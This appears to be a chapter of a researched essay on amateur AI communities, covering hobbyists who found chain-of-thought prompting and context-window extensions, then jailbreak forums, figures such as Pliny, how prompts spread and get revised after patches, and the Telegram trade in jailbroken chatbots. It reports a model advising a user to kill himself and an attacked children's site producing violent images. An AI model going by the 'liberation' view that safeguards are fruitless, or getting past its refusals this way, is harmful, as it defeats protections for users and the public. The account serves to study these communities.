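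The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, visited amateur laboratories only occasionally and relied partly on academics for news of the movement. One of its officials told Eireiner that it also gathered covert "intelligence" on possible security risks. Secret monitoring may reveal things that amateurs would not tell an official, but it doesn't help them work safely or give them a reason to report problems. After the United Kingdom left the European Union, British amateurs asked for looser rules on genetic modification. Officials replied that they had no plans to change the main regulations.

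Edward You moved on to other work in 2019. He helped protect the development and distribution of COVID-19 vaccines, then worked in intelligence on threats to new technologies, and has since retired from the FBI. He now worries more about American dependence on China for medicines and genetic data than about amateurs or someone using AI to design a deadly virus. Much of the early trust depended on him, although the coordinator posts do not. Jorgensen said in 2011 that his willingness to reach out had impressed her.

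Some critics now think business threatens the movement's independence more than the police do. The legal scholar Ikemoto argues that DIY biology already serves the interests of established science and that the biotechnology industry could easily take it over. Several Germans told Eireiner that they felt uneasy when companies approached them, while Canadians were more willing to see start-ups grow out of their laboratories. Many groups have too little money to be selective about who funds them. Most of the Canadian and British amateurs Eireiner interviewed said money was their biggest problem.

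## Hobbyists who found unadvertised abilities in AI models, 2020 to 2026

Exploring an AI model takes much less money and time than amateur biology, which requires rent and equipment and where a single experiment can take weeks. None of the hobbyists described here had to break a safeguard. In 2020 players of a text game could try one of the most advanced language models in the world from a web browser, and some of them got it to do things that its developer had not reported. In 2023 members of an online forum made models read far longer texts than the developer had trained them on. By 2026 hobbyists were using general-purpose models to read old ciphers and rebuild video games.

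### Arithmetic in a fantasy game

OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3 in May 2020 and at first let only selected outsiders use the model directly. Many more people could use it through AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types what a character says or does and a language model writes what happens next. That July, players could choose a version called Dragon, which ran on GPT-3.

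GPT-3 usually got multiplication wrong if a user asked for the answer straight away. Gwern writes in *NN Inner Monologue* that players found a way round this in July 2020. They had a fictional character work through the problem one step at a time in conversation, and the model then often reached the right answer. Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists the surviving evidence. On the anonymous forum 4chan, one player put the questions to Holo, a wise wolf from a Japanese fantasy series. A Twitter user called KaryoKleptid posted similar results on 17 July.

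Writing out the steps helps because GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computing for each piece of text it produces, which is too little for a long sum. When it writes down its working, it can use the earlier steps in later ones. Gwern also shows with a simple calculation how a small improvement in each step can make a large difference to the answer. If a problem has five steps and GPT-3 gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all five right only about 59% of the time. If it gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all five right about 95% of the time.

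Robertson (2020), in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, used AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers. One copy of the game picked out the next number and another kept the running total. He thought anyone patient could repeat this in an hour, but a reader who tried something similar got increasingly confused replies. Another reader warned that the most popular demonstrations would tend to be those that best hid how much work the human was doing, but saw only a little of that in Robertson's.

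### Who was first

In April 2026 Reisner, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, told this story under the headline *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. But in 2017, three years before the players, Ling and colleagues had trained a model to explain its solutions to maths problems. The players made a narrower discovery, that a large general-purpose model could already do this given only the right prompt.

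The players were well ahead of the universities and company laboratories on that point. In November 2021, Nye and colleagues published their work on "scratchpads", where a model writes out intermediate results. Google's paper on the method, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues), followed in January 2022, 18 months after KaryoKleptid's posts.

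The players had often steered the model in the middle of a problem, so nobody could tell how much of the success was theirs. At Google, Wei and colleagues tested the method with eight worked examples written in advance, using the same eight on four of their five sets of maths problems. On the hardest set, the scores of the largest models more than doubled. Scores improved almost not at all when the models were asked for a row of dots instead of steps, or for the steps after the answer, which suggests that the reasoning itself was helping. The method worked only in models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. GPT-3 has 175 billion, which may be why players of earlier versions of the game had not noticed the effect.

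Academics got most of the credit. A 2022 survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, attributes the method to Wei and colleagues and mentions Nye and colleagues as forerunners. But the players' work was in the research literature by February 2021, when *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) credited Robertson and KaryoKleptid by name and explained that most good techniques were appearing on blogs and social media. Google's paper cites Reynolds and McDonell, but on a different point, how results vary with the choice of examples.

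Gwern calls the academic papers rediscoveries, which fits the dates. But the researchers didn't necessarily take the idea from the game. Teachers have long told pupils to show their working, so several groups could easily have thought of it independently.

Companies later trained models to work through problems step by step, so a user in 2026 rarely has to ask for steps. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, explains that companies now train models on problems with answers a computer can check, and that the models learn by themselves to break a problem into intermediate steps. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), one such model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt in May 2026.

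### What the LLaMA leak made possible

AI Dungeon's players could change only the text they sent to GPT-3, because OpenAI kept the model's weights on its own computers.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies had already spread widely. In March a programmer released llama.cpp, free software that could run the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop, and enthusiasts gathered on a new Reddit forum, r/LocalLLaMA.

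Many of them had no permission from Meta to use the weights, although the discoveries that followed bypassed no safeguard. The leak let them open up the model and change how it handled text. It also let people who wanted models that refused nothing do the same. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial uses, so amateurs no longer needed leaked files.

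### Longer texts from a Reddit forum

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has to keep track of their order. Meta trained LLaMA on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. If a user gave it a longer passage, the later tokens had position numbers that had not appeared in training, and its output became nonsense.

In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev, who was training a model for role-playing stories, published a simple solution that scales the position numbers down to fit the range the model was trained on. To read 8,192 tokens, four times the original limit, one divides every position by four. Token 6,000 then gets position 1,500, which is within the original range, and the next token gets 1,500.25. The model was not originally trained on fractional positions, but after a little extra training it handles them much better than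 it handles numbers beyond its range.

Chen and colleagues at Meta had been working on the same idea. On 27 June, about a week after kaiokendev's post, they published a paper that extended LLaMA's context window to 32,768 tokens with no more than 1,000 steps of extra training. They acknowledged the hobbyist's post as concurrent work.

Within about two days, a Reddit user called bloc97 improved on both. LLaMA records a token's position with something like the hands of a clock, which turn at different speeds. The fast hands distinguish a token from its neighbours, and the slow ones show roughly where in the text it is. Dividing every position by four slows all the hands equally, which makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart. Instead, bloc97 slowed mainly the slow hands and left the fastest almost unchanged. This let people use LLaMA on texts of more than 8,000 tokens with no extra training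 and little loss of quality.

EleutherAI, a research group that began as an online community of volunteers, describes mixed results from comparing bloc97's method with Meta's. bloc97's version predicted long texts better without retraining the model, but that advantage did not carry over to every case. Another user, emozilla, soon posted a variation that adjusted the stretching to the length of the text. By mid-July, llama.cpp had settings for the new methods, and the programmer who added them cited kaiokendev, the Meta paper and bloc97's Reddit post.

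About two months after their posts, bloc97 (Bowen Peng) and emozilla (Jeffrey Quesnelle) published a more efficient method under their own names, with two colleagues, in *YaRN* (Peng and colleagues, 2023). The paper cites the earlier posts by their writers' forum handles. *YaRN* needed a tenth as much training text as previous methods and reached about 128,000 tokens. A leading machine-learning conference accepted the paper for 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the method in its V3 model that year, and OpenAI used it in the open-weight models it released in 2025. *LongRoPE2* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, cites bloc97's method with the forum's name, "LocalLLaMA", as the author.

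Meta's researchers would have published their method even without kaiokendev, so the first hobbyist saved the field perhaps a week. Amateurs contributed more through the series of improvements that followed, which came quickly because each person could test the previous person's idea the day it appeared.

### Ciphers and video games in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, an amateur could get a new result from an AI model without a clever prompt or any change to the model. In October, the news agency AFP reported a burst of solutions to historical ciphers (*'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, Digital Journal, 2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

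Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity firm, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode a well-known letter that Napoleon sent to Marmont, one of his generals, in 1809. Nobody had managed to read the whole letter since. Church gave the model a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French army journal. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) notes that the model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, which normally takes two different specialists. OpenAI had not advertised the model as able to read Napoleonic letters, and Church found out that it could by trying.

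*Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026) relayed news in September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. The first reader to comment linked to a document that set out to refute the solution. A wrong key will almost certainly produce gibberish somewhere in a long letter, but this cipher is only two lines long, so several readings may make sense and a plausible solution may still be wrong.

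Hobbyists who rebuild video games have a better test, because they can compare their work with the original game. Programmers write a game in source code that people can read, and a compiler turns it into the machine code that players buy. In matching decompilation, volunteers write new source code until it compiles into exactly the same machine code as the original. They can then improve the game, for example by adapting it to wide screens. According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), these projects avoid leaked material, and players must supply their own legally obtained copy of the game.

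Reverse engineering a game used to take teams of volunteers years. AI agents can now do much of the work because they can compile each attempt, compare it with the original and try again without human help. McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some groups have given up altogether.

The site decomp.dev announced on 15 October that it was closing. According to Rétrologie, in *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, its creator started it in 2024 to bring decompilation projects together, and its progress bars encouraged volunteers by showing each small advance. Koebler (2026), in the headline of *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, says the site closed because AI had made the work too easy. But the creator himself complained that people were abusing the volunteers' published code, often with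 AI, and that this had broken the community side of the hobby. GamesRadar+, in *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*, blames a wave of "low-effort AI slop".

Both explanations are probably right. A progress bar means little when AI can fill it overnight, and volunteers have less reason to publish careful work if strangers will use it in ways they dislike. People who rebuild games with AI can continue without the site, but outsiders have lost an easy way to see what they are doing.

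### Why amateurs made these discoveries

All these discoveries came from places where many people were trying different things for their own reasons. A research plan would probably not have included asking a cartoon wolf character to do multiplication. Most such experiments lead nowhere, and the failures leave few traces, so the famous cases make amateurs look more productive than they are. But forum members can keep experimenting despite a very high rate of failure because they enjoy it.

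Each attempt also took little time or money. A player could try a new conversation in minutes, and a LLaMA user could change a few lines of code and run the model again that evening. The phone phreaks had the same advantage, since they could practise on free numbers. Amateur biologists did not, which helps explain why they had made fewer discoveries after more than a decade.

Being able to check results quickly matters at least as much, because without it a forum may spread mistakes as fast as discoveries. Anyone with a calculator can check a sum, and software can score how well a model predicts a long text. The game rebuilders have the strictest check, while the disputed two-line cipher had one of the weakest.

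Finally, hobbyists wanted others to see what they had done. The 4chan players posted screenshots, and bloc97 replied in public to a paper that was two days old. This boasting put each method in front of people who could test and improve it. Boasting works only while members trust one another to give credit, and decomp.dev closed partly because members had lost that trust. It also works best when a method keeps working after it is published. Meta had no reason to stop people from giving its models longer texts, whereas a company will try to block a jailbreak prompt as soon as it sees one.

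### What evaluators miss without them

Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that researchers published the step-by-step method 19 months after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, so a model already in public use had been much more capable than people thought. He suggests, worryingly, that it may be impossible to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release.

The player KaryoKleptid posted his results only seven weeks after OpenAI's paper. For most of the 19 months, the ability was visible on forums that few researchers read. An evaluator in 2020 could have closed much of the gap by reading players' posts.

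Reynolds and McDonell show how much an official test can understate a model's ability. They repeated OpenAI's French-to-English translation test on a mid-sized version of GPT-3. With OpenAI's format and no worked examples, the model scored 18.7 out of 100. With a plainer format, just the name of each language followed by a colon, it scored 33.3, which was better than the 27.9 it scored with OpenAI's format and ten examples. In many of the failures, the model had continued the French text instead of translating it, so the test partly measured whether the model recognized the task. Reynolds and McDonell had the time and money to study only one task closely, but Wei and colleagues, who tested many more, also treat scores from ordinary prompting as a lower bound on what a model can do.

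The forum's work on longer texts also shows that testing an open-weight model's original files is a poor guide to what people will be running a few months later. An evaluator who tested LLaMA as Meta supplied it would have correctly reported that it failed beyond 2,048 tokens. Four months after the leak, that limit no longer applied because users had changed the model.

Some of this has become easier since 2020, because models now work in steps by themselves and evaluators can have AI agents try thousands of prompts. Amateurs are also a poor guide to the most dangerous abilities. A hobbyist can check a model's arithmetic but cannot safely check whether its advice on making a pathogen is correct. Evaluators need specialists and secure laboratories for those subjects.

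Evaluators still have to decide what to test, and because they are few and have similar training, they may not think to test some of the odd things that a model's many users want from it. As Gwern put it, "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". An evaluator can therefore report with confidence that a model can do something dangerous, but a report that it can't is provisional. The developer should repeat the tests after release, using the methods users have found by then.

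## How jailbreak forums find, share and hide methods, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people were soon posting screenshots of answers it should have refused to give. Unlike the hobbyists who extended the limit on how much text LLaMA could read, jailbreakers faced a company that could read the same forums and block the methods posted there. Anyone who found a jailbreak therefore had to choose whether to show it off or keep it secret so that it would continue to work.

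### Who tries to get past a refusal

About a quarter of the regular chatbot users in a British survey had tried to get something that the chatbot had refused to give them. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) analysed answers from 906 adults who used a chatbot at least once a week in mid-2024. Those who had tried named fun, testing the limits and wanting the information about equally often, and some gave all three reasons. Women made up 26% of those who tried but 42% of the regular users.

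The survey's definition of jailbreaking is very broad and includes attempts that failed. One respondent had been writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert themselves wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would better describe most of this activity.

Far fewer people publish what they find. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues found 803 accounts that had shared at least one jailbreak prompt between December 2022 and December 2023, and 79% had shared only one. Just 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days, posting an average of nine each. The busiest, on the chat service Discord, posted 36 prompts in 250 days and moved on to newer models as companies released them.

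### Fun, worry and the hope of a job

For *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, when the activity was so new that it had no agreed name. Six participants called it prompt engineering, while others suggested hacking, alchemy or spellcasting. The researchers approached the most active people in online discussions, then asked each of them for more names. Participants included professors, students, Microsoft and Google employees, and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The study calls the activity red teaming, but most participants did it in their own time, not as a job for the system's owner.

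Most participants did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Another wanted a fight scene between Tolkien's Tom Bombadil and the Marvel hero Drax. The model instead wrote a story in which the two sat in the woods, discussed their feelings and hugged, and he decided this was better. Some played games with a fixed goal, such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead. One participant set these challenges for his friends and family.

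Many also worried about where the technology was going. One wanted to show the public that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not have it under control. Another said that developers had to hear about prompt injection because it had no fix, which made some products unsafe to build. They did not agree about what counted as harm. Several thought that rude or racist output got too much attention. They more often cited misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of breaking into products built on language models as serious dangers.

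Attention was a reward too. One participant asked ChatGPT to rewrite a rap song in the style of Chaucer, and about 100,000 people saw the result. Another admitted to the "banal" reason that he wanted somebody to hire him to do this.

Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious, but that finding partly reflects how they chose participants. They looked for people who shared their work openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview. The study is good evidence that a curious, public-spirited group existed in the first weeks of ChatGPT, but not of how large that group was compared with the people who kept quiet.

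Some interviewees described unpleasant experiences. One man, testing a model set up as a counsellor, told it about his own fairly ordinary problems, and it suggested that he kill himself. Another described falling into "a sort of a trance state" and losing an hour or two to something he had not meant to try. The interviewers did not set out to study the effects on participants, so these two remarks are weak evidence of how common such experiences are or how years of this work affect people.

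### Hacking with a machete

Apart from the professionals, most participants spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. They seldom had a theory of why something might work. One said it felt like hacking at something with a machete. Another said he had a pile of powders and potions rather than a toolbox, because people know what their tools do.

Few of the people interviewed kept proper records. One maintained a spreadsheet that scored different models, but most had scattered notes and screenshots, and many felt guilty about it. Other people's posts partly made up for this. A few enthusiasts collected examples in blog posts and online repositories, where anyone could look up what had worked before. Even members of a professional team said they had abandoned their academic framework and started copying what Twitter users were doing.

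Because answers arrived in seconds and in plain language, a newcomer could see at once whether an attempt had worked. Inie and colleagues cite an experiment with 92 people in which participants without special training jailbroke models, although those who rated their own knowledge highly tended to do better.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, used a collection of 2.2 million chatbot conversations to test whether amateurs' methods become steadily more elaborate as companies improve their defences. They compared a sample of jailbreak attempts with ordinary chats on about a dozen measures, including length, variety of vocabulary and predictability. Nearly all the differences were negligible. Users' messages did not become more complex over time either, while the chatbots' replies became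 less toxic in June 2023. The researchers concluded that human jailbreaking has a practical limit and that talk of an endless arms race is mistaken.

Their evidence is weaker than the size of the collection suggests. They counted a conversation as an attempt if software rated the user's words as toxic, and as a success if it rated the reply as toxic too. This test counts swearing at a chatbot as a jailbreak attempt but misses polite requests for dangerous instructions. The measures also describe only the text a person typed, so they miss the time spent finding it, which could be a whole evening even for a simple sentence.

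Shen and colleagues used a better test for this purpose, because they collected prompts that users had labelled as jailbreaks. These were about one and a half times as long as other shared prompts and grew longer during 2023. So casual attempts may well be as simple as Creo and colleagues say, but the prompts that circulate on forums took more work.

### The life of a find

A jailbreak often starts with someone wondering whether a model would do a particular thing. A first success proves little, because the model may answer the same request differently the next time. So the person tries again, changes something, and perhaps shows a few friends. One interviewee told Inie and colleagues about group chats in which about a dozen active Twitter users picked up each other's odd results and played with them "exactly like improv".

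The next step is a public claim, usually a screenshot or the prompt itself. It can come within hours of a model's announcement. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time, and by 2:29 p.m. a jailbreaker known as Pliny had posted a way past its restrictions, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024). A public post shows who was first and lets strangers check the claim. Shen and colleagues noticed that the comments under such posts were often about whether the prompt worked.

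*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how people copied jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website that collected them from early 2023. People uploaded prompts, and the site published them after a brief check. Members voted for the prompts that worked and against the ones that failed. The most popular appeared at the top of the list, so a visitor who knew nothing about language models could start there. Members could change their votes at any time, so a prompt could lose its place after it stopped working.

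In tests for the 2025 study *PrompTrend*, jailbreak prompts from online communities rarely worked. Those from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1%, and those from the code-sharing site GitHub 1.3%. Shen and colleagues sorted jailbreaks into families with similar wording and found that the larger families spread further and lasted longer. A small family typically appeared in two places, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger families reached seven places on average, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. The researchers suspect that people kept copying and altering those prompts because they worked.

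After a jailbreak prompt spreads, the company may block it, though not always as quickly as it could. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the larger families on a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, and on average they succeeded 69% of the time. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT that November, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But one of the most effective prompts had already been online for more than 240 days.

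After an update blocks a jailbreak prompt, people revise it and the cycle starts again. Jailbreak prompts were longest on average in June, September and November 2023, the same months OpenAI released updates. This suggests that people were rewriting their prompts in response, although the timing alone does not prove it. Lightly edited copies of the most effective prompts also got past the November update much more often than the originals did.

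This may explain a contradiction in VentureBeat's article, which reports that OpenAI patched the GPT-4o jailbreak, but Pliny says in the interview that no company has ever fully patched one of Pliny's jailbreaks, because a few retries or small changes get them working again. OpenAI had probably blocked the published wording, while Pliny counted any revised version as the same jailbreak. No outsider seems to have tested Pliny's claim. Some fixes last longer, though. In the winter of 2022, one of Inie and colleagues' participants was surprised that a well-known kind of prompt injection no longer seemed to work at all on Anthropic's model.

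### Counting prompts from the outside

Shen and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts on public platforms, and many later accounts of the forums rely on its numbers. Those numbers now describe an earlier period. The study ended in December 2023, and on the one site that recorded which model each jailbreak targeted, nine in ten were for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI replaced long ago.

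The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing collections. They picked out likely jailbreaks using the labels members had put on their own posts, and two researchers checked the prompts from the forums by hand. Of the total, 1,405 prompts, or about 9%, were jailbreaks. Three people then independently classified a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost every time.

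The study's best-known figure, 131 "jailbreak communities", is a count of the families of similar prompts described above, not of groups of people. The researchers compared the wording of every pair of jailbreak prompts, linked those that were similar enough and used software to group the linked prompts into clusters. About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts. One person could contribute to several clusters, and two people with prompts in the same cluster might never have spoken to each other.

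The study also found that until August 2023, most of each month's new jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, more than 75% appeared on prompt-sharing websites, especially FlowGPT, where users could browse by tag. On average, a family of jailbreaks reached these websites 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord, but by the autumn some families appeared only on FlowGPT.

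Part of that shift may come from where the researchers looked. They found their Discord servers by searching for "ChatGPT" in a public directory and examining the 20 largest results, so they would have missed a small server with a less obvious name. They did not collect from 4chan or Telegram, could not see private messages, and relied on members to label jailbreaks as jailbreaks. People who wanted to stay hidden had reason to avoid the places the study covered. If such people left Reddit for a private channel during 2023, the move would appear in the data only as a drop in Reddit activity.

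*PrompTrend*, a newer study, found a larger role for Discord, where 42.9% of the jailbreaks in the study first appeared. This need not conflict with the earlier study, since a website may hold most of the prompts in circulation even if people developed many of them elsewhere.

### Sharing or keeping quiet

Jailbreakers who want recognition have a reason to publish, because people can't admire a jailbreak they haven't seen. Publishing earns them recognition only if others credit their work properly, and the early jailbreakers were careful about this. When Inie and colleagues interviewed a man who had written a widely read post full of examples, he insisted that most of the examples were other people's work and pointed out that the original names were visible in the screenshots.

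Fear that a company will block a method discourages people from sharing it. Members of one Discord server asked one another not to post prompts on public sites, to avoid detection. Shen and colleagues found that one family of jailbreaks took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, much longer than usual. The method did eventually get out, as secrets kept by a group of strangers tend to, but a few months is a long time for a method that a company could block as soon as it noticed.

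Keeping a method secret has drawbacks too. A finder who tells nobody gets no help with testing and has no proof of having been first. With so many people trying things at once, somebody else may publish the same idea the next day, which gives even a cautious finder some reason to post early.

Money can push people to publish a jailbreak or to keep it secret. A public demonstration may lead to paid testing work for AI companies, but a jailbreak that everyone can copy is worth little to a buyer. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that people often cannot report a jailbreak privately instead, because many developers give outsiders no way to do so. Most existing reporting schemes require people to sign broad secrecy agreements, and developers grade the reports by standards they do not explain. Under those terms, somebody who wants both a repair and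 some recognition will do better by posting on social media. Anthropic's reporting programme of June 2026 offers another route, but only for one company's models.

Few of the early jailbreakers held back for fear of doing harm. Of the 28 people interviewed, only one mentioned being criticised for publicising jailbreaks, and that had happened once. Another participant's experience shows why more of them might have worried. Someone had shown him a website that wrote and illustrated stories for children, and he explained how an attack on it would work. He did not attack the site himself, but the people he told did, and it began to produce pictures of beheadings.

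That story also bears on the claim that jailbreakers perform a public service. Companies did learn from public posts. Inie and colleagues report that developers, who urgently needed people to find their models' weaknesses, came to use collections kept by a few enthusiasts. But a public post informs developers and potential attackers at the same time. It does more good than harm if the developer acts on it quickly or if the method was of little use anyway. In early 2023 the second condition usually held, because the models could provide little that a determined person could not find elsewhere. That defence is much weaker for models that can carry out long hacking tasks unaided.

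Finally, jailbreakers worry about losing their accounts or getting into legal trouble. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that companies had sent warnings but never a ban, and that it was hard to know what to fear without a clear law on jailbreaking. Jailbreakers have since learned from a ban on Reddit that they can lose their forums too. The usual compromise is a pseudonym, which lets a jailbreaker build a reputation over several years without revealing their real name to companies or the police.

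The phone phreaks had many of the same habits. They learned by trying things, met in conversations that ran for weeks, used nicknames and hoped the phone company would hire them. Al Gilbertson listed twelve people at the centre of the phreaks' network, about as many as one jailbreaker counted on Twitter fifty years later. The phreaks had less reason to fear repairs, because AT&T needed decades to rebuild its network, so John Draper kept his numbers secret mostly to avoid arrest. Jailbreakers have had less to fear from the police and more from updates that can block their methods overnight. Their methods also spread faster, because anyone can paste a prompt into a chatbot, while a reader of *YIPL* had to buy parts and solder them together.

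### Pliny the Liberator

The most famous jailbreaker uses the names Pliny the Prompter and Pliny the Liberator, after the Roman naturalist. Pliny had no previous experience of jailbreaking, and it is unclear exactly when Pliny started. VentureBeat dates Pliny's Discord group to May 2023, but in an interview a year later Pliny claimed to have been jailbreaking for only about nine months.

The group, BASI PROMPT1NG, started with a handful of friends from Twitter. They made up games for one another and competed to extract the hidden instructions from customised versions of ChatGPT. Notes for a later podcast, Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, list a second jailbreaker, John V, as a co-founder and give the membership as 40,000. Membership is a poor measure of how many people jailbreak, because joining is free and most of the accounts that Shen and colleagues found had posted only one jailbreak.

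Pliny finds jailbreaks, often within hours of a model's release, and publishes them for anyone to use. Pliny also teaches, and says the group exists to show others how prompting and jailbreaking work. Beginners can ask questions there. Pliny is also the person journalists call, so one person's opinions have come to represent a large and varied community.

Pliny's opinions are more radical than the ones Inie and colleagues recorded. Pliny speaks of "liberating" AI models and wants companies to remove most of their restrictions, partly for the sake of free information and partly to reduce the chance of a future conflict between people and sentient machines. Jailbreaks also produce jokes, songs and medical or financial analysis that the restrictions would block. Pliny is also motivated by an intense dislike of being told that something is off limits, and regards each jailbreak as a victory over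 a company's large staff and budget.

In the VentureBeat interview, Pliny defended jailbreaking as the best chance of finding dangerous weaknesses and repairing them in time, but also called safeguards "relatively fruitless endeavors". These arguments are hard to reconcile, because there is little point in reporting weaknesses to a company if its repairs are useless. The UK AI Security Institute's tests partly support both. Its experts always got through eventually, but they came to need hours instead of minutes, and a delay like that will stop many less skilled or less patient people.

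The open Discord group now has a smaller group around it, called BT6. Notes for the Latent Space podcast describe BT6 as a collective of 28 hackers, admitted in two rounds after checks on their skill and integrity. Its members say they want AI security research to happen in public, and they turn down work if they cannot publish the resulting data. Pliny stayed out of Anthropic's $30,000 jailbreaking challenge partly because the company would not release the data. The members want openness about methods and models but privacy for the people involved. BT6 vets its members, and Pliny and John V disguised their voices for the podcast.

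A group that admits anyone cannot control how its members use what they learn. VentureBeat found that people had posted AI pictures of Taylor Swift drinking alcohol in the Discord group's channel for adult material, despite a block on making images of public figures. When asked about such pictures, Pliny wondered whether the person who wrote the prompt, the company or the model was responsible. BT6, which vets its members, can at least expel them. In a Discord group of 40,000, a person who leaves or loses their account has already seen what others posted.

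### Four platforms, four jobs

By 2026 jailbreakers were using several platforms for different purposes, according to Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats. Its researcher Ryan Aliapoulios explained the findings in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. People come across jailbreaking methods and tools on 4chan, develop them together on Discord, and sell them on Telegram. They advertise on X (formerly Twitter), often with links to Discord servers.

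This arrangement could have arisen without planning, because each platform suits a different activity. Anyone can read 4chan without an account, which makes it easy to stumble on something new. Discord suits people who want to work through a problem together, away from a general audience. X has the largest audience, so it is the best place to boast. Aliapoulios admitted that his account of X was based more on impression than on the data.

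The *PrompTrend* figure for first appearances fits Discord's role as a workshop. There is less evidence about 4chan because Shen and colleagues left it out of their study. Reddit supplied many of the jailbreaks in that study but is missing from Open Measures' list of main platforms. Jailbreakers may have moved, but the two groups of researchers also searched different places.

The 2026 findings also use darker language. Inie and colleagues met people who were playing, while Open Measures writes about threat actors. The difference partly reflects a real change, because jailbreaking has grown from a niche interest and attracted people who want to make money from it. It also reflects who is observing, since Open Measures looks for threats and IT Brew treats jailbreakers and sellers of stolen data as much the same people. IT Brew does concede that breaking an AI company's rules can be safe and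 legal, and says threat actors are hard to track partly because the line between unethical and criminal use is thin.

The evidence is strongest for Telegram's role as the marketplace. Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report*, from another security company, counted about 13.6 million posts advertising illicit AI services on Telegram in one October, more than twice as many as in September. Signal came second with about 27,000, and Reddit had about 10,000. These adverts cover far more than jailbreaks, including tools for identity fraud. The counts are also a poor guide to the number of sellers or sales, because one seller with an automated account can post the same advert thousands of times.

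## The sale of jailbroken access and the move to open models, 2023 to 2026

Sellers on Telegram charge for what most jailbreakers give away. Since 2023, sellers have offered jailbreak prompts, stolen accounts and subscriptions to chatbots that supposedly refuse nothing. By 2026, their customers could also use free open-weight models from which other people had already removed the safeguards.

### What the sellers offer

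Prompts are the cheapest goods. In June 2026, a member of the hacking forum Exploit wrote that Telegram channels and bots sold jailbreak prompts at low prices, according to the *Flash Report* from ZeroFox, which monitors such forums and channels for its clients. The report also describes a Telegram user who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model but named no price. ZeroFox found nobody on Telegram selling a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in the week after its release.

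Cyber Security News reported that members of BreachForums, another hacking forum, were selling stolen ChatGPT accounts in 2023. Paubox, an email company, reported that people were still selling stolen access to AI services in August 2026. It also described MessiahGPT, a subscription service that advertised help with malware and fraudulent emails from $8 a month.

A subscription to jailbroken access saves the buyer from hunting for a prompt that still works, but few sellers have their own model. According to ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026), some put a jailbreak in front of a mainstream model, some resell ordinary access at a higher price, and some take the money and disappear. WormGPT was one of the first well-known criminal chatbots, and The Record reported that the versions on sale in 2025 were existing models that the sellers had adapted. Rapid7, a security company, found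 real demand for criminal AI services, but many of the services were short-lived, deceptive or old products under new names.

Most of this information comes from companies that sell protection against cybercrime and so have a reason to exaggerate the threat. ThreatDown's report warns readers that they have six months to prepare and recommends the kinds of product the company sells. Its finding that criminals mostly rent other people's models is easier to believe, because it makes them look less formidable. Sophos' *AI in the underground* is similarly restrained, describing criminals who doubt that AI is much use to them and many boasts that nobody has confirmed.

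### Kriminal and Luciferus

Kriminal's website, which anyone could find through Google, promised an AI that answers everything. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* lists a free plan and four paid ones, from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. Customers could also pay ten cents a message. Extras included dossiers on people for 55 to 90 cents each.

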